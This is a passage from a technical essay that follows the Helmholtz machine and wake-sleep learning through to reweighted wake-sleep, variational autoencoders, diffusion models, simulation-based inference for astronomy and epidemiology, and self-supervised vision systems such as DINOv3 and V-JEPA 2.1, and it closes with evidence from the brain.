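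| Fully visible | 50.9 | 67.8 | 38.2 | 35.9 | 72.9 |
| Best possible | 36.5 | 63.5 | 36.8 | unknown | unknown |

Wake-sleep did about as well as slower ways of training this kind of network in a small fraction of the time, so its approximations did little harm in practice. Gibbs sampling, which is exact in principle, did worse than wake-sleep on two of the three artificial data sets in the table, probably because it had not run for long enough.

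The comparison with the mixture model shows that allowing several simultaneous causes helps when the parts of an image are independent. Frey, Hinton and Dayan made each digit pair by joining two unrelated digits, so a model that treated the two halves separately would need about twice as many bits for a pair as for a single digit. Wake-sleep needed 80.4 bits, close to twice its single-digit figure, which is 78.2. The mixture model needed 92.7 bits, well over twice its single-digit figure of 37.5, because it has to use a separate cluster for each combination of digits. When each image came from a single cluster, the mixture model was nearly perfect and the Helmholtz machine did poorly, because it could not learn that its causes exclude one another.

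The fully visible network beat wake-sleep on both digit tasks and trained about a hundred times faster. It had no hidden causes, yet it gave the best description of handwritten digits in the study. Frey, Hinton and Dayan concluded that someone with a new data set should try the two simple models first. The result also means that a system can become very good at predicting images without inferring anything Helmholtz would have recognised as their causes.

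### Several guesses instead of one

In the ordinary wake phase, the machine makes one guess at the hidden causes of an image and trains its generative weights as if the guess were right. Bornschein and Bengio (2014), in *Reweighted Wake-Sleep*, drew several guesses and gave each a weight:

ω = p(x,h) / q(h|x)

Each guess's weight is the probability of the guess and the image together under the generative model, divided by the probability that the recognition model gave to that guess. Guesses that explain the image well therefore count for more. The weights are then scaled to add up to 1.

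In the three-unit machine, for example, the untrained recognition model gives the hidden unit an even chance of being on for the image (1,1). A guess with the unit on has a weight of 0.534, and a guess with it off has a weight of 0.072. If three out of five guesses have the unit on, their scaled weights add up to 0.92, so the generative weights learn as if the unit were on with that probability. The true posterior is 0.88, while ordinary wake-sleep would learn from a value of 0.5 on average. With only one guess, the scaled weight is always 1, and the method reduces to ordinary wake-sleep.

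Bornschein and Bengio tested the method on MNIST, a standard set of 28 × 28-pixel images of handwritten digits. The table gives the estimated average number of nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits) needed to encode a test image, for networks with layers of 200 hidden units.

| Hidden layers | Ordinary wake-sleep | Reweighted | Reweighted, with linked recognition units |
|---|---|---|---|
| one | 116.3 | 103.1 | 95.0 |
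| three | 101.3 | 90.1 | 88.9 |

The last column gives results for a recognition model that sets the units of a layer one after another, each depending on the earlier ones, so it can represent explaining away. This model improved the results even though the generative model stayed the same, which is direct evidence that independent recognition units had limited the machines' performance. However, setting units in sequence is slower on modern hardware than setting them in parallel.

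Bornschein and Bengio also tested the two ways of training the recognition model separately, in a network with three hidden layers. Training it on fantasies alone gave a score of 93.4 nats, where lower is better. Training it on weighted guesses about real images gave 92.8, and using both gave 91.9. Leaving it untrained gave 171.4. Training the recognition model at all therefore mattered much more here than whether it was trained on fantasies or real images.

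Most of Bornschein and Bengio's best models for MNIST had links between the pixels, as the fully visible network did, and only one layer of random hidden units. Bornschein and Bengio did not know whether this was due to a problem with training deeper models. Again, much of the ability to predict images seems to come from relations between pixels rather than from a hierarchy of hidden causes.

Andriy Mnih and Karol Gregor had improved on wake-sleep in another way. In 1996, Dayan and Hinton had found that following the true slope of the free energy gave signals too noisy for practical learning. Mnih and Gregor reduced the noise, partly by training an extra network to predict the usual size of the signal, which they then subtracted. With three hidden layers, their method gave an upper bound of 96.7 nats on the negative log-likelihood, compared with 104.4 for ordinary wake-sleep.

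Várady and colleagues later returned to Helmholtz machines with on/off units, training one with twelve layers of hidden units on MNIST. They also tried the "sleep well" procedure, which takes many sleep steps for every wake step and has a better theoretical guarantee than ordinary wake-sleep. It needed fewer rounds, but each round took so much longer that training was slower overall.

### One objective for both halves

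Variational autoencoders, which Diederik Kingma and Max Welling introduced in 2013, removed the sleep phase. Danilo Rezende and colleagues developed the same approach independently. Both halves of the network learn by lowering the free energy, which we can write as

F(x) = −Σ q(h|x) log₂ p(x|h) + KL(q(h|x) ‖ p(h))

The first term is the average length of the image's description once the causes are known. The second is the description length of the causes, which grows as the recognition model's output moves away from the prior. For continuous causes, the sum becomes an integral.

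The difficulty had always been to work out how a change in the recognition weights affects the first term when the hidden states are random. Kingma and Welling's solution was to make the causes continuous and to keep the randomness separate from the weights. The recognition model outputs a mean μ and a spread σ for each cause, and the cause takes the value

h = μ + σε

where ε is a random number from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose that μ is 0.5, σ is 0.2 and ε happens to be 1, so h is 0.7. With the same ε, a mean of 0.51 would have given 0.71. Backpropagation can therefore calculate how a small change in the mean would have changed the image that the generative model produces. An on/off unit gives no such information. If it stays off when its probability of being on is 0.5, it would almost certainly have stayed off at 0.51 too.

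Kingma and Welling compared their method with wake-sleep on images of digits and faces, and found that it learned considerably faster and reached a better bound in every experiment. Their method corrects two faults of the sleep phase by training the recognition model on real images and with the same divergence as the generative model.

But the usual version still treats the hidden causes as independent given the image. It also gives them a bell-curve prior, so the rotation problem remains. Any preference for a unit that stands for light over one that mixes light and paint has to come from elsewhere, such as the recognition model's independence assumption. As Várady and colleagues note, the single objective doesn't carry over directly to on/off causes, which is why people who want such causes still use versions of wake-sleep.

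Generative adversarial networks, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, have no recognition model. A generator makes images, and a second network called the discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. The generator learns to make images that the discriminator classifies as real. Hu and colleagues showed that variational autoencoders can be seen as extending the wake phase and adversarial networks as extending the sleep phase, since they reduce divergences in opposite directions. On this reading, a variational autoencoder contains a discriminator that only keeps generated images out of training. When Hu and colleagues replaced it with one that learns, the autoencoder could also train on images it generated, and its results improved.

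### Diffusion models

Unlike a variational autoencoder, which learns both recognition and generation, a diffusion model has a fixed recognition process and learns only the generative half. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues proposed this design in 2015, borrowing the idea from the physics of systems out of equilibrium. It became the basis of many image generators.

The fixed process adds a little random noise to an image at each of many steps, often a thousand, until nothing but noise remains. The result after t steps has a simple formula:

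x_t = √a_t x₀ + √(1 − a_t) ε

Here x₀ is the original image and ε is random noise with one value for each pixel. The number a_t falls from nearly 1 at the start to nearly 0 at the end. When a_t is 0.25, for example, a pixel that started at 1 becomes 0.5 plus 0.87 times its noise. To train the generative half, a program takes a real image, picks a step, adds that step's amount of noise and has a network predict the noise. The trained network can then make a new image by starting from pure noise and removing it bit by bit.

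In the terms of the Helmholtz machine, each noisy version of the image is a hidden layer, and training is a wake phase without a sleep phase. A fixed process adds noise to real images layer by layer, and the generative weights learn to recover each layer from the one above. Because this recognition process has no weights, it never has to learn to invert a generative model that is still changing. The generative task is also easy, because when each step adds very little noise, a bell curve is enough to describe the reverse step, even if the images themselves have a complicated distribution.

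In 2020 Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel trained such a model on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, without using the labels. Its pictures had the best score at the time for models trained without labels, although it needed more bits to describe the images than the best competing models for which a bit count was reported. The score, the Fréchet inception distance, compares real and generated pictures using the internal activity of another network, which had been trained on labelled photographs. As with the 1995 digits, labels were used in the experiment but not to train the model itself.

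Fixing the recognition process is a drawback for anyone interested in perception, because the hidden layers are as large as the image and the top one contains almost no information about it. Nothing in the design corresponds to a short list of causes such as "bump" and "light from above". If the model represents causes, it must do so in the internal activity of the network that removes the noise, and some researchers use that activity for recognition.

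### Sleep training with a scientific simulator

Scientists often already have a generative model. An epidemiologist can write a program that simulates an outbreak from a rate of infection, and an astronomer can write one that draws a patch of sky from a list of stars. The difficult part is inferring the causes from the data. Simulation-based inference uses the program to make many examples with known causes and trains a network to recover those causes. In neural posterior estimation, a common version, the network outputs a probability distribution over the causes. Regier (2025), in *Neural Posterior Estimation with Autoregressive Tiling for Detecting Objects in Astronomical Images*, points out that this method is reweighted wake-sleep with only the sleep phase.

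A good simulator removes the main objection to sleep training, which is that fantasies differ from real data. *Generalization Gap in Amortized Inference* notes that sleep training with a perfect generative model is equivalent to training on the real data with the same divergence. *GenSBI* (2026) describes neural posterior estimation as the most widely adopted strategy for simulation-based inference. Its great practical advantage is speed, as the Helmholtz machine's was over Gibbs sampling. After training, it can draw from the posterior for a new observation in milliseconds. *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) covers alternatives that train a network to estimate the likelihood, or its ratio to the probability of the data, but these need a further sampling or optimisation step to reach the posterior.

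*Variational Inference for Deblending Crowded Starfields* (Liu, McAuliffe and Regier, 2021) used wake-sleep to find stars in telescope images. In a crowded field, one bright spot may be a single bright star or two dim ones close together. The generative model draws a random number of stars, gives each a position and brightness, blurs them as the telescope would, and adds background light and noise. Most of this structure comes from physics and stays fixed, but training also estimates the blur and the background.

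The researchers tested the system, StarNet, on images of a dense star cluster called M2 from a ground-based telescope. They checked its results against a catalogue from the Hubble Space Telescope, which has about 20 times the resolution. StarNet was more accurate than both a standard astronomical program and a method that samples from the posterior. It took 0.2 seconds to process a 100 × 100 pixel image, compared with 30 minutes for a fast version of the sampling method.

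The sleep phase suited this problem because the number of stars is discrete, which is awkward for methods that need causes to vary smoothly. Methods that minimise the free energy also tend to get stuck, because there is little indication of which way to move a guessed star that is far from any real one. In the sleep phase, the network learns from images the program has generated, so the position of every star is known.

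StarNet divides the image into small tiles and treats the stars in different tiles as independent, which leads to the same error as with the dark patch. Suppose a star lies exactly on the border between two tiles, so the network gives each tile a probability of 0.5 of containing it. If the network samples the tiles independently, it reports one star half of the time, and two stars or none a quarter of the time each. Regier colours the tiles like a checkerboard, processes one colour at a time, and lets the answer for each tile depend on the answers for neighbouring tiles already processed. If the network has placed the star in the first tile, it can then leave it out of the second. This greatly improved the match between the network's probabilities and how often it was right. The errors matter because astronomers add up such results over whole populations of stars and galaxies. By one estimate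 that Regier cites, 62% of the objects imaged by the Rubin Observatory's survey will overlap with others.

*Simulation-Based Inference for Probabilistic Galaxy Detection and Deblending* (2026) applies the approach to galaxies, whose varied shapes are harder to model than points of light. One network outputs probabilities for the number and positions of the objects in each tile. Another reduces each galaxy to a code from which the system redraws it without its neighbours. This code is a single estimate, so the system represents uncertainty about the number and positions of objects but not about each galaxy's appearance.

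Simulators are never perfect, so the gap between fantasies and real data comes back in a milder form. For example, sky brightness and blur vary from one image to the next. In *Neural Posterior Estimation for Cataloging Astronomical Images with Spatially Varying Backgrounds* (2025), networks trained on simulated images with varied backgrounds and blur detected objects more reliably across different parts of the sky. They did no worse than a network trained for a single setting, even on images made with that setting. Varying the simulator can therefore protect against errors its designers expect, but it helps less with errors they don't.

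Because the network produces answers so quickly, researchers can also check whether its probabilities are well calibrated. They simulate hundreds of new data sets and count, for example, how often the true cause falls inside the range to which the network assigns 90% probability, which should be about 90% of the time. The check tests whether the network has inverted the simulator correctly, but not whether the simulator is a good model of the world.

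Recognition models have changed a great deal since 1995. According to *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026), researchers have adapted diffusion models and related generators to serve as recognition models, so that one generative model produces the distribution over the causes in another. These can represent complicated posteriors that a layer of independent units cannot.

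Fixing the simulator also fixes the meaning of the hidden causes. StarNet's output refers to stars because people wrote a program in which those numbers are the positions and brightnesses of stars. This avoids the ambiguity that affects networks that learn their own causes. No person labelled the training images, but human knowledge entered through the program, so the training is label-free only in the ordinary sense. An infant or a network trained on photographs has no such program to start from.

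Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation-Based Empirical Bayes*, let the system learn one more part of the generative model, the prior. One of their examples is a set of measles reports from 40 British cities between 1944 and 1965. A simulator turns values for transmission, seasonal variation and reporting into a series of cases, but nobody knows how these values are distributed across cities. Their method works in rounds:

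1. Simulate outbreaks using the current prior, and train a recognition network on them.
2. Apply the network to the real data from every city.
3. Average the resulting distributions over causes, and use the average as the new prior.

The first step is a sleep phase, and the other two together act as a wake phase that trains only the prior. Shen and colleagues describe the ideal version as a form of the EM algorithm. The method improved on simulation-based inference with a fixed prior in tests on simulated data, people's choices between products, and the measles reports.

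They also proved that, with an exact recognition network and unlimited data, the method converges to the true prior, and its distance from that prior shrinks by at least a fixed proportion in every round. The proof requires the simulator to be "prior-identifiable", meaning that different priors produce different distributions of data. How fast the method converges depends on how strongly a difference between priors shows up in the data.

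The shaded disc fails this condition. Suppose the simulator renders discs correctly, bumps and dents are equally common, and the system starts with a prior of 60% for light from above. It then assigns a probability of 0.6 to a bump lit from above when the disc is bright at the top, and 0.6 to a dent lit from above when the disc is dark at the top. The average over all discs is 60% for light from above, so the prior does not change, and the same happens from any other starting value. If the images also included cast shadows that revealed the direction of the light, a single round would be enough to find the right value.

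## Vision systems trained without labels today

No simulator covers everything a camera might photograph, so general vision systems have to learn from the pictures themselves. The best-known ones trained without labels have something like the recognition half of a Helmholtz machine but no generative half, so they don't model how images arise. Other systems start from a generator of images or video, which is closer to what Helmholtz described, but today's strong generators learned from captions.

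### Matching altered views

One method trains a network to give the same output for two altered versions of a picture. A program makes two copies of a photograph, each with a different crop, flip or change of colour. The network turns each copy into a list of numbers, called its representation, and training makes the two lists more alike. The network could achieve this by giving the same list for every picture, which would make the lists useless. Researchers call this collapse. Contrastive learning prevents it by also pushing apart the lists for different photographs, on the assumption that they show different things.

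Even without labels, whoever picks the alterations decides what the network will ignore. Lao (2026), in *Position*, points out that a left-to-right flip is harmless for most objects but can change the meaning of a road sign. For the shaded disc, the harmful alteration would be an upside-down flip, because it turns the image of a bump into the image of a dent. A network that learned to treat both images alike could not tell bumps from dents.

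The DINO family of networks, from Meta, replaces the pushing apart with a teacher. A student network learns to copy a teacher network, and the teacher is a slowly changing average of the student. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, describe the largest version. Its training treats each photograph as follows:

1. A program cuts out two large crops and eight small ones.
2. The teacher turns each large crop into scores for about 256,000 categories. These have no names, and the system forms them as it learns.
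3. The student receives the crops and learns to match the scores that the teacher gave to a different crop of the same photograph. A crop of the dog's ear should therefore lead to the same scores as a crop of most of the dog.
4. Each of the teacher's weights moves slightly towards the student's:

θ_teacher ← m θ_teacher + (1 − m) θ_student

The number m is just below 1. At 0.999, the teacher would be roughly an average of the student over the last thousand steps. The training also hides patches of the image from the student, which has to reproduce the teacher's output for those patches. To prevent collapse, the program spreads the teacher's scores over the categories and penalises representations that crowd together.

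DINOv3, like wake-sleep, starts with two untrained networks that train each other. But its student and teacher both map images to representations, and neither generates images. A Helmholtz machine can stop representing the causes of its images, as in the dark patch example, but its score still penalizes every pixel it fails to predict. DINOv3 has no such penalty, so only the extra rules keep its representations informative.

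Even with these rules, long training can damage what the network learns. Siméoni and colleagues found that after about 200,000 steps, their network kept improving at naming the object in a photograph but got worse at marking where things were. The representations of unrelated image patches had grown too similar. The researchers fixed this by pulling the pattern of similarities between patches back towards the pattern in an earlier version of the teacher. The score for labelling every pixel of a scene rose from 50.3 to 55.7, while accuracy at naming objects barely changed.

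### Predicting the representation of a hidden part

Another recipe hides part of a video and trains a network to predict what belongs there, but in the network's own code instead of in pixels. Meta's V-JEPA 2.1, which Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues (2026) introduced in March 2026, learns this way from clips of 16 frames:

1. A program removes patches from the clip.
2. An encoder turns the remaining patches into representations.
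3. A predictor receives these, along with the positions of the missing patches, and outputs a representation for each missing patch.
4. A slowly updated copy of the encoder processes the complete clip and supplies the targets.

Training reduces the average difference between the predictions and the targets:

L = (1/|M|) Σ_{i∈M} |P(E(x))_i − E′(y)_i|

Here M is the set of hidden patches, x is the clip with patches missing, y is the complete clip, E is the encoder, E′ is its slow copy and P is the predictor. L would be zero if the encoder output the same numbers for every input, so collapse is a danger here too. The main safeguard is that training uses the error to adjust the encoder and predictor but never the slow copy.

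The formula covers only the hidden patches, and Mur-Labadia and colleagues suspected that this was why the previous version, V-JEPA 2, kept so little local detail. Training did not reward it for representing a visible patch accurately, so it could use that patch to store information about the whole scene. When they applied the loss to the visible patches as well, a smaller test network's score for labelling every pixel rose from 22.2 to 33.8, but its accuracy at recognising actions fell from 72.8% to 62.5%. Applying the loss at several depths of the encoder recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy, and more images and a larger network improved both results.

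V-JEPA 2.1 also comes closer than DINOv3 to Helmholtz's idea that perceivers test their expectations by moving. Mur-Labadia and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on recordings of robot arms to predict how each movement would change the representation. A robot then used these predictions to search for movements that would lead to the scene in a picture of the goal. With V-JEPA 2.1, the robot grasped a cup in 8 of 10 tests, compared with 6 of 10 with V-JEPA 2. Ten tests is a small number, and the robot's own movements played no part in training the encoder.

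### How well they see

Researchers usually test a frozen network by training a small readout on labelled examples. For ImageNet, a collection of photographs that people sorted into 1,000 categories, DINOv3's readout is a single layer of about 4.1 million weights. The network below it has 6.7 billion weights, which it learned without category names.

The table compares DINOv3 with SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder, two networks trained to match images to captions. The last row shows a network trained on a collection of 3 to 4 billion labelled images, and its scores come from a slightly different procedure.

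| Network | Training signal | ImageNet (% correct) | Difficult photographs, ObjectNet (% correct) | Labelling every pixel, ADE20k (% overlap) | Depth error, NYUv2 (metres) | Finding an object, VOC 2007 (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | images only | 88.4 | 79.0 | 55.9 | 0.309 | 66.1 |
| SigLIP 2 | captions | 89.1 | 78.6 | 42.7 | 0.494 | 20.5 |
| Perception Encoder | captions | 89.3 | 80.2 | 38.9 | 0.590 | 14.2 |
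| ViT-22B | labels | 89.5 | 74.3 | – | – | – |

Meta's *Introducing DINOv3* calls DINOv3 the first self-supervised model to beat caption-trained ones on a broad range of vision tests. It does beat them by wide margins on tests of where things are and how far away they are, but it is still slightly behind at naming the main object in ImageNet photographs. One likely reason is that a caption may mention a dog and a sofa but rarely describes where one ends and the other begins.

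Both caption-trained networks learned from more than 40 billion image–text pairs, whereas DINOv3's main training set had about 1.7 billion images, which it went through more than once.

The last column is the best evidence for learning without labels, because its readout doesn't learn from any labelled examples. An algorithm splits each photograph into regions by comparing the representations of its patches, and the result counts as correct if it locates a real object. The test uses people's labels only to score the results and to tune one threshold for each network. DINOv3 found an object in about two thirds of the photographs, so it had learned something about which patches belong together without labels.

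V-JEPA 2.1 has 2 billion weights and learned from 142 million images and 1.6 million hours of video. In the comparison by Mur-Labadia and colleagues, it estimated depth about as well as DINOv3 but was about seven points behind at labelling every pixel. It recognised 77.7% of actions in short clips correctly, 6.6 points more than DINOv3. Single photographs contain little information about movement, so it makes sense that a network trained on video would do better at recognising actions.

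### Recognition with an image generator

A generative classifier recognises things by using a generator in reverse. Suppose a photograph shows either a cat or a dog, and a diffusion model has learned to make pictures from text. The classifier works like this:

1. Add random noise to the photograph.
2. Have the model remove the noise, once with the description "a photo of a cat" and once with "a photo of a dog".
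3. Measure how far each reconstruction is from the original photograph.
4. Repeat this with other random noise, and choose the description with the smaller average error.

The method uses the error as a proxy for the probability of the image given the description, so it approximately applies Bayes' rule, as Hinton and colleagues did when they classified digits with ten networks. It is slow because every candidate description needs its own runs of the model, whereas DINOv3 and its readout score all 1,000 ImageNet categories in one pass.

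The principle also works for video. Hochlehnert, Wiedemer and colleagues (2026), in *Video models are in-context learners*, gave the open video generator Wan 2.1 a scene and three possible camera positions, then picked the continuation that the model rated most likely. This was right 99.49% of the time, compared with a third for guessing.

Generative classifiers also rely on shape, as people do. Researchers test this with images that combine the outline of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) reports that people go by the shape 96% of the time, with individuals between 92% and 99%. Three generators used as classifiers were in the same range, with Imagen at 99%, Stable Diffusion at 93% and Parti at 92%. Most networks that go straight from image to category rely more on texture. Among models, ViT-22B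 previously had the strongest preference for shape, and it is larger than all three generators and learned from more data.

One plausible explanation is that a network trained only to separate categories can use any clue that works, often just a patch of fur, whereas a generator also has to produce the shape of the cat. But these generators also differ from ordinary classifiers in training data and architecture, so the comparison can't show that generation itself produces the preference for shape. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) also finds that generative models lean more towards shape, though the preference varies a lot between kinds of object. A purely generative model in the same tests gave erratic answers because its classification layer was untrained.

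Imagen, Stable Diffusion and Parti all learned from pictures paired with captions, which are a form of label. Of today's systems, the generative classifier is the closest to recognition by Bayes' rule, but its hidden causes are descriptions that people had already attached to pictures.

### Video generators on tasks they never trained for

Image and video generators can also carry out vision tasks by drawing the answer. Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, gave Google's video generator Veo 3 a picture and a written instruction. For edge detection, they asked for a video in which the edges turn into black outlines and the objects fade away. They tested 62 tasks informally and seven quantitatively, using 18,384 generated videos in all.

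Veo 3 scored 0.77 on edge detection, compared with 0.90 for the best specialised system. Some of its outlines were more detailed than the reference drawings, which lowered its score. For marking out separate objects it scored 0.74, slightly above the image generator Nano Banana and below a specialised system. The 50 test pictures were easy, with one to three large objects each. Wiedemer and colleagues counted the best of ten attempts at each picture, which raised both scores.

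A language model rewrites the prompt before Veo receives it, so some answers may have come from the language model. Wiedemer and colleagues suspected this for Sudoku puzzles. They found that a language model alone could not reliably solve several other tasks, including mazes, from the picture. Veo's score for marking out objects also depended on the prompt. It fell from 0.74 to 0.66 when the prompt asked for a white background instead of a green one, perhaps because green screens are common in video. A poor result may therefore reflect a bad prompt as much as poor perception.

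The later paper *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* (2025) describes video generators outlining anatomical structures in CT scans. In November 2026, Hochlehnert and colleagues tested two generators, Google's Gemini Omni 1.1 and Seedance 2.5, and found that they improve on most tasks when the prompt includes solved examples. These tasks include estimating surface orientation and human pose, and following an object through a video. Depth estimation improved less, and neither generator yet rivals specialised systems.

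In one of their tests, the example seems mostly to have shown the generator what a correct answer looks like. The task was to swap and shift a picture's colours according to an exact rule. Given only the written rule, Omni 1.1 did no better than leaving the picture unchanged. A single example reduced the error in 31 of 32 prompt arrangements for still images, and an example output alone helped nearly as much as an input-output pair. Where the generator had to work out a rule, as in mazes, the error fell more gradually as examples were added. These examples are labels, though very few, and the generator's weights stay the same.

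Other researchers adapt the model's weights. Gabeur, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners*, mixed a small amount of vision data into the training of Nano Banana Pro. The resulting model, Vision Banana, gives its answers as coloured pictures that a program converts into measurements. It scored 69.9 at labelling every pixel of street scenes, compared with 65.2 for the specialised SAM 3. Neither had trained on that test's own examples, and a system that had done so scored 84.2. Vision Banana also narrowly beat the best specialised systems at estimating depth and surface orientation. Its extra training data consisted of web images labelled by other models and synthetic scenes with known answers.

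In *Generative Models are Generalist Multi-Task Dense Predictors*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) attach a small trained readout for each task to a video generator's internal activity, so the output doesn't have to be a picture. In *Video Generation Models are General-Purpose Vision Learners*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) turn the video generator Wan 2.1 into GenCeption, a system that produces its output in a single pass. Most of GenCeption's extra training came from 7,500 synthetic videos of people, yet it also worked on real videos of animals. The same network learned almost nothing when it started from random weights instead of the generator's.

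GenCeption is a recognition network built from a generator's weights. Once adapted, it doesn't generate candidate scenes and compare them with the input, so it is less like Helmholtz's account of the crystal drawings than a generative classifier is. All these generators also learned to follow text, which requires pictures or videos paired with descriptions. Wang and colleagues see this as an advantage, and they credit the training on text and video for GenCeption's ability to pick out kinds of object not covered in its extra training. The generators' success is good evidence that learning to generate teaches a network a lot about vision, but because they trained on descriptions, it is weak evidence that this works without labels.

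### What people still supply

People influenced which images DINOv3 learned from, although it trained without captions. Siméoni and colleagues started with about 17 billion public images from Instagram. They used DINOv2, an earlier network, to group similar images, then sampled evenly from the groups to get 1.689 billion. They added images that resembled those in chosen collections, along with several public data sets. One training batch in ten came entirely from ImageNet, without its labels.

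To measure the effect of these choices, they trained a network for a shorter time on each kind of data:

| Training images | ImageNet (%) | Plant and animal species (%) | Retrieving pictures of Paris landmarks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| unselected | 84.8 | 70.1 | 63.3 |
| sampled evenly from groups | 85.4 | 81.3 | 85.2 |
| similar to chosen collections | 86.7 | 86.0 | 82.7 |
| the final mixture | 87.2 | 87.0 | 85.9 |

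Selection made little difference on ImageNet but a large one for species and landmarks, which are probably rare in people's ordinary posts. Much of the gain came from sampling evenly, which doesn't require anyone to say which subjects matter. Human choices still influenced the selection, because DINOv2 had learned from a curated set of images.

Even unselected photographs reflect human choices about what to photograph and which pictures to keep. Lao notes that a web search for "tiger" returns mostly centred animals in typical poses, and that the cups in a search for "cup" often have their handles on the right. Matching two crops of a photograph works best when both contain the same object, which photographers make likely by centring their subjects. Lao shows that DINO networks do worse on ImageNet when researchers add more generic pictures with no central object to the training set.

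Researchers also use labelled tests to guide the design of these systems. Mur-Labadia and colleagues compared different strengths of V-JEPA 2.1's new loss by their scores on labelled pixels and labelled actions. They also raised the share of training clips from Something-Something, a collection of videos of people handling objects, from 5.6% to 17%. V-JEPA 2.1's score for recognising actions comes from the same collection. The larger share probably made little difference to that score, because their whole change to the data mixture raised it by only half a point. For DINOv3, Siméoni and colleagues chose the settings of the ImageNet readout using the same images that they report scores for. On a newer set of test images, DINOv3's small deficit against the caption-trained networks almost disappeared, at 81.4% against 81.6%.

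One objection to singling out hidden supervision is that all learning depends on assumptions. Lao agrees that assumptions are unavoidable and often useful, and asks only that researchers state them, including the source of the images, how they were altered and any tuning on test data. He also accepts that some useful assumptions come from the world. For instance, parts of an object usually move together, and two views of a scene have to fit the same geometry. In Helmholtz's account, people relied on similar regularities when they learned about space by moving their eyes.

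Hidden supervision therefore weakens the claim that these networks learned from raw experience more than the claim that they learned without labels, because choosing a photograph of a cup doesn't tell the network what a cup is or where its edges are. The network trained on unselected images still reached 84.8% accuracy on ImageNet. People supplied the category names afterwards, through a readout with less than a thousandth as many weights as the network.

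### Pixels or representations

Researchers disagree about whether a network should learn to predict images at all. Opponents argue that most of an image is detail that doesn't matter for recognition, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree. In the noisy bar images that Frey and colleagues used, for example, more than nine tenths of the bits encoded random pixels. A network scored on pixels gains little by finding the causes of an image, and may use most of its capacity on irrelevant detail. Randall Balestriero and Yann LeCun made a similar argument in 2024, which Lao cites for the point that reconstruction can favour features that are not the most useful for perception. Siméoni and colleagues likewise report that predicting representations leads to more powerful, higher-level features. For years the results supported this view, and Gabeur and colleagues acknowledge that early attempts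 to learn vision by generating images did worse than other methods.

The argument for training on pixels is that they contain everything a perceiver could need, and that a network that has to reproduce them can't collapse. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training*, trained a network called Pixio to fill in hidden parts of 2 billion web images, with little human selection. On depth estimation, 3D reconstruction, labelling pixels and robot learning, it matched or beat a DINOv3 network trained at a similar scale. This is better evidence than the results of the text-to-video generators, because Pixio was trained without text.

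Wang and colleagues compared the approaches on depth estimation. They gave several networks the same extra training on 7,500 synthetic videos and measured the average error as a share of the true depth.

| Network before the extra training | What it had learned to do | Weights (billions) | Average depth error |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | predict hidden representations | 0.6 | 28.1% |
| VideoMAE V2 | fill in hidden pixels | 0.6 | 17.5% |
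| VideoMAE V2 | fill in hidden pixels | 1 | 15.4% |
| Wan 2.1 | generate video from text | 1.3 | 12.2% |
| Wan 2.1 | generate video from text | 14 | 9.3% |

Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the generative objective makes the difference, rather than just the data or the size of the network. Their comparison can't separate these explanations, because Wan 2.1 was also trained with captions and on different videos, and its larger version has far more weights. The fairest test is between V-JEPA and VideoMAE V2, both at 0.6 billion weights, and VideoMAE V2, which predicts pixels, does better. But this V-JEPA is an older version. Mur-Labadia and colleagues later showed that scoring only the hidden patches left V-JEPA 2 weak at estimating depth, and their changes cut its error on indoor scenes from 0.642 to 0.307 metres. Much of V-JEPA's disadvantage may therefore come from a fault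 that they have since corrected.

Networks trained without generating anything can also match the generators when given more labelled data. The large version of GenCeption, a generator, reached an average depth error of 7.1% with 8,080 labelled training videos. VGGT-Ω, a specialised system that starts from the non-generative network DINOv3, reached 6.7% with about 3 million labelled videos and one fourteenth as many weights.

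The two kinds of training may also teach different things. *PoseBench* (2026) cites tests of matching corresponding parts of different objects, such as the ears of two different dogs. Representations from a diffusion model did better than DINO's, and so did the two together. *A Controlled Study of Self-Supervised Image and Video Pretraining under Limited Resources* (2026) combined the objectives during training. Adding the task of filling in hidden pixels to DINOv2's training slightly improved five of six scores, including a 0.6-point rise in ImageNet accuracy. Only the score for depth in driving scenes got worse. Adding a diffusion objective, which also trains the network on pixels, mostly made the results worse. The training runs were short, so a larger budget might change the result, but on this evidence how a network learns from pixels matters more than whether it does.

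## Evidence from brains and behaviour

The Helmholtz machine was also a proposal about the cerebral cortex, the brain's outer layer. The cortex's visual areas form a rough hierarchy, and where one area sends fibres up to the next, other fibres usually run back down. Dayan and Hinton suggested that the upward fibres act as recognition weights and the downward fibres as generative weights, and that each area serves as a layer of hidden units.

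Wake-sleep suits this idea because its learning rule is local. Ororbia (2023), in *Brain-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, finds little or no physiological evidence that brains learn by backpropagation. He sorts the proposed alternatives into six families, so biological plausibility alone can't single out wake-sleep. Dayan and Hinton acknowledged that most evidence on synapses pointed to Hebb's rule, which strengthens a connection when the cells at both ends are active together, rather than to the delta rule that wake-sleep uses. But they argued that Hebb-like mechanisms could implement something like the delta rule.

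They also conceded that the machine leaves out a lot of the anatomy. It treats the units in a layer as independent given the layer below, which is "far from true in the cortex", where neighbouring neurons excite and inhibit one another. It also omits the top-down effects of real perception. *Higher-level spatial prediction in natural vision across mouse visual cortex* reports that context affects neurons in the visual cortex of mice, which responded less strongly to parts of natural images that the surroundings made predictable. Dayan and Hinton sketched a machine with connections inside each layer, but it would be slower because it would need time to settle on each image.

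Dayan and Hinton expected the top units of the single network trained on all ten digits to specialise, each responding to one digit or one style of a digit. The units didn't, and trying to recognise digits from the network's hidden activity was not fruitful. The network had compressed the images well, but by finding what they called the "wrong" sort of structure.

If the cortex works like a Helmholtz machine, its activity when there is nothing to see should resemble its average activity during natural vision. Internally generated activity, perhaps in sleep, should also help train recognition, and the assumptions that animals and people rely on when they see should depend on their experience.

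### Activity in the dark

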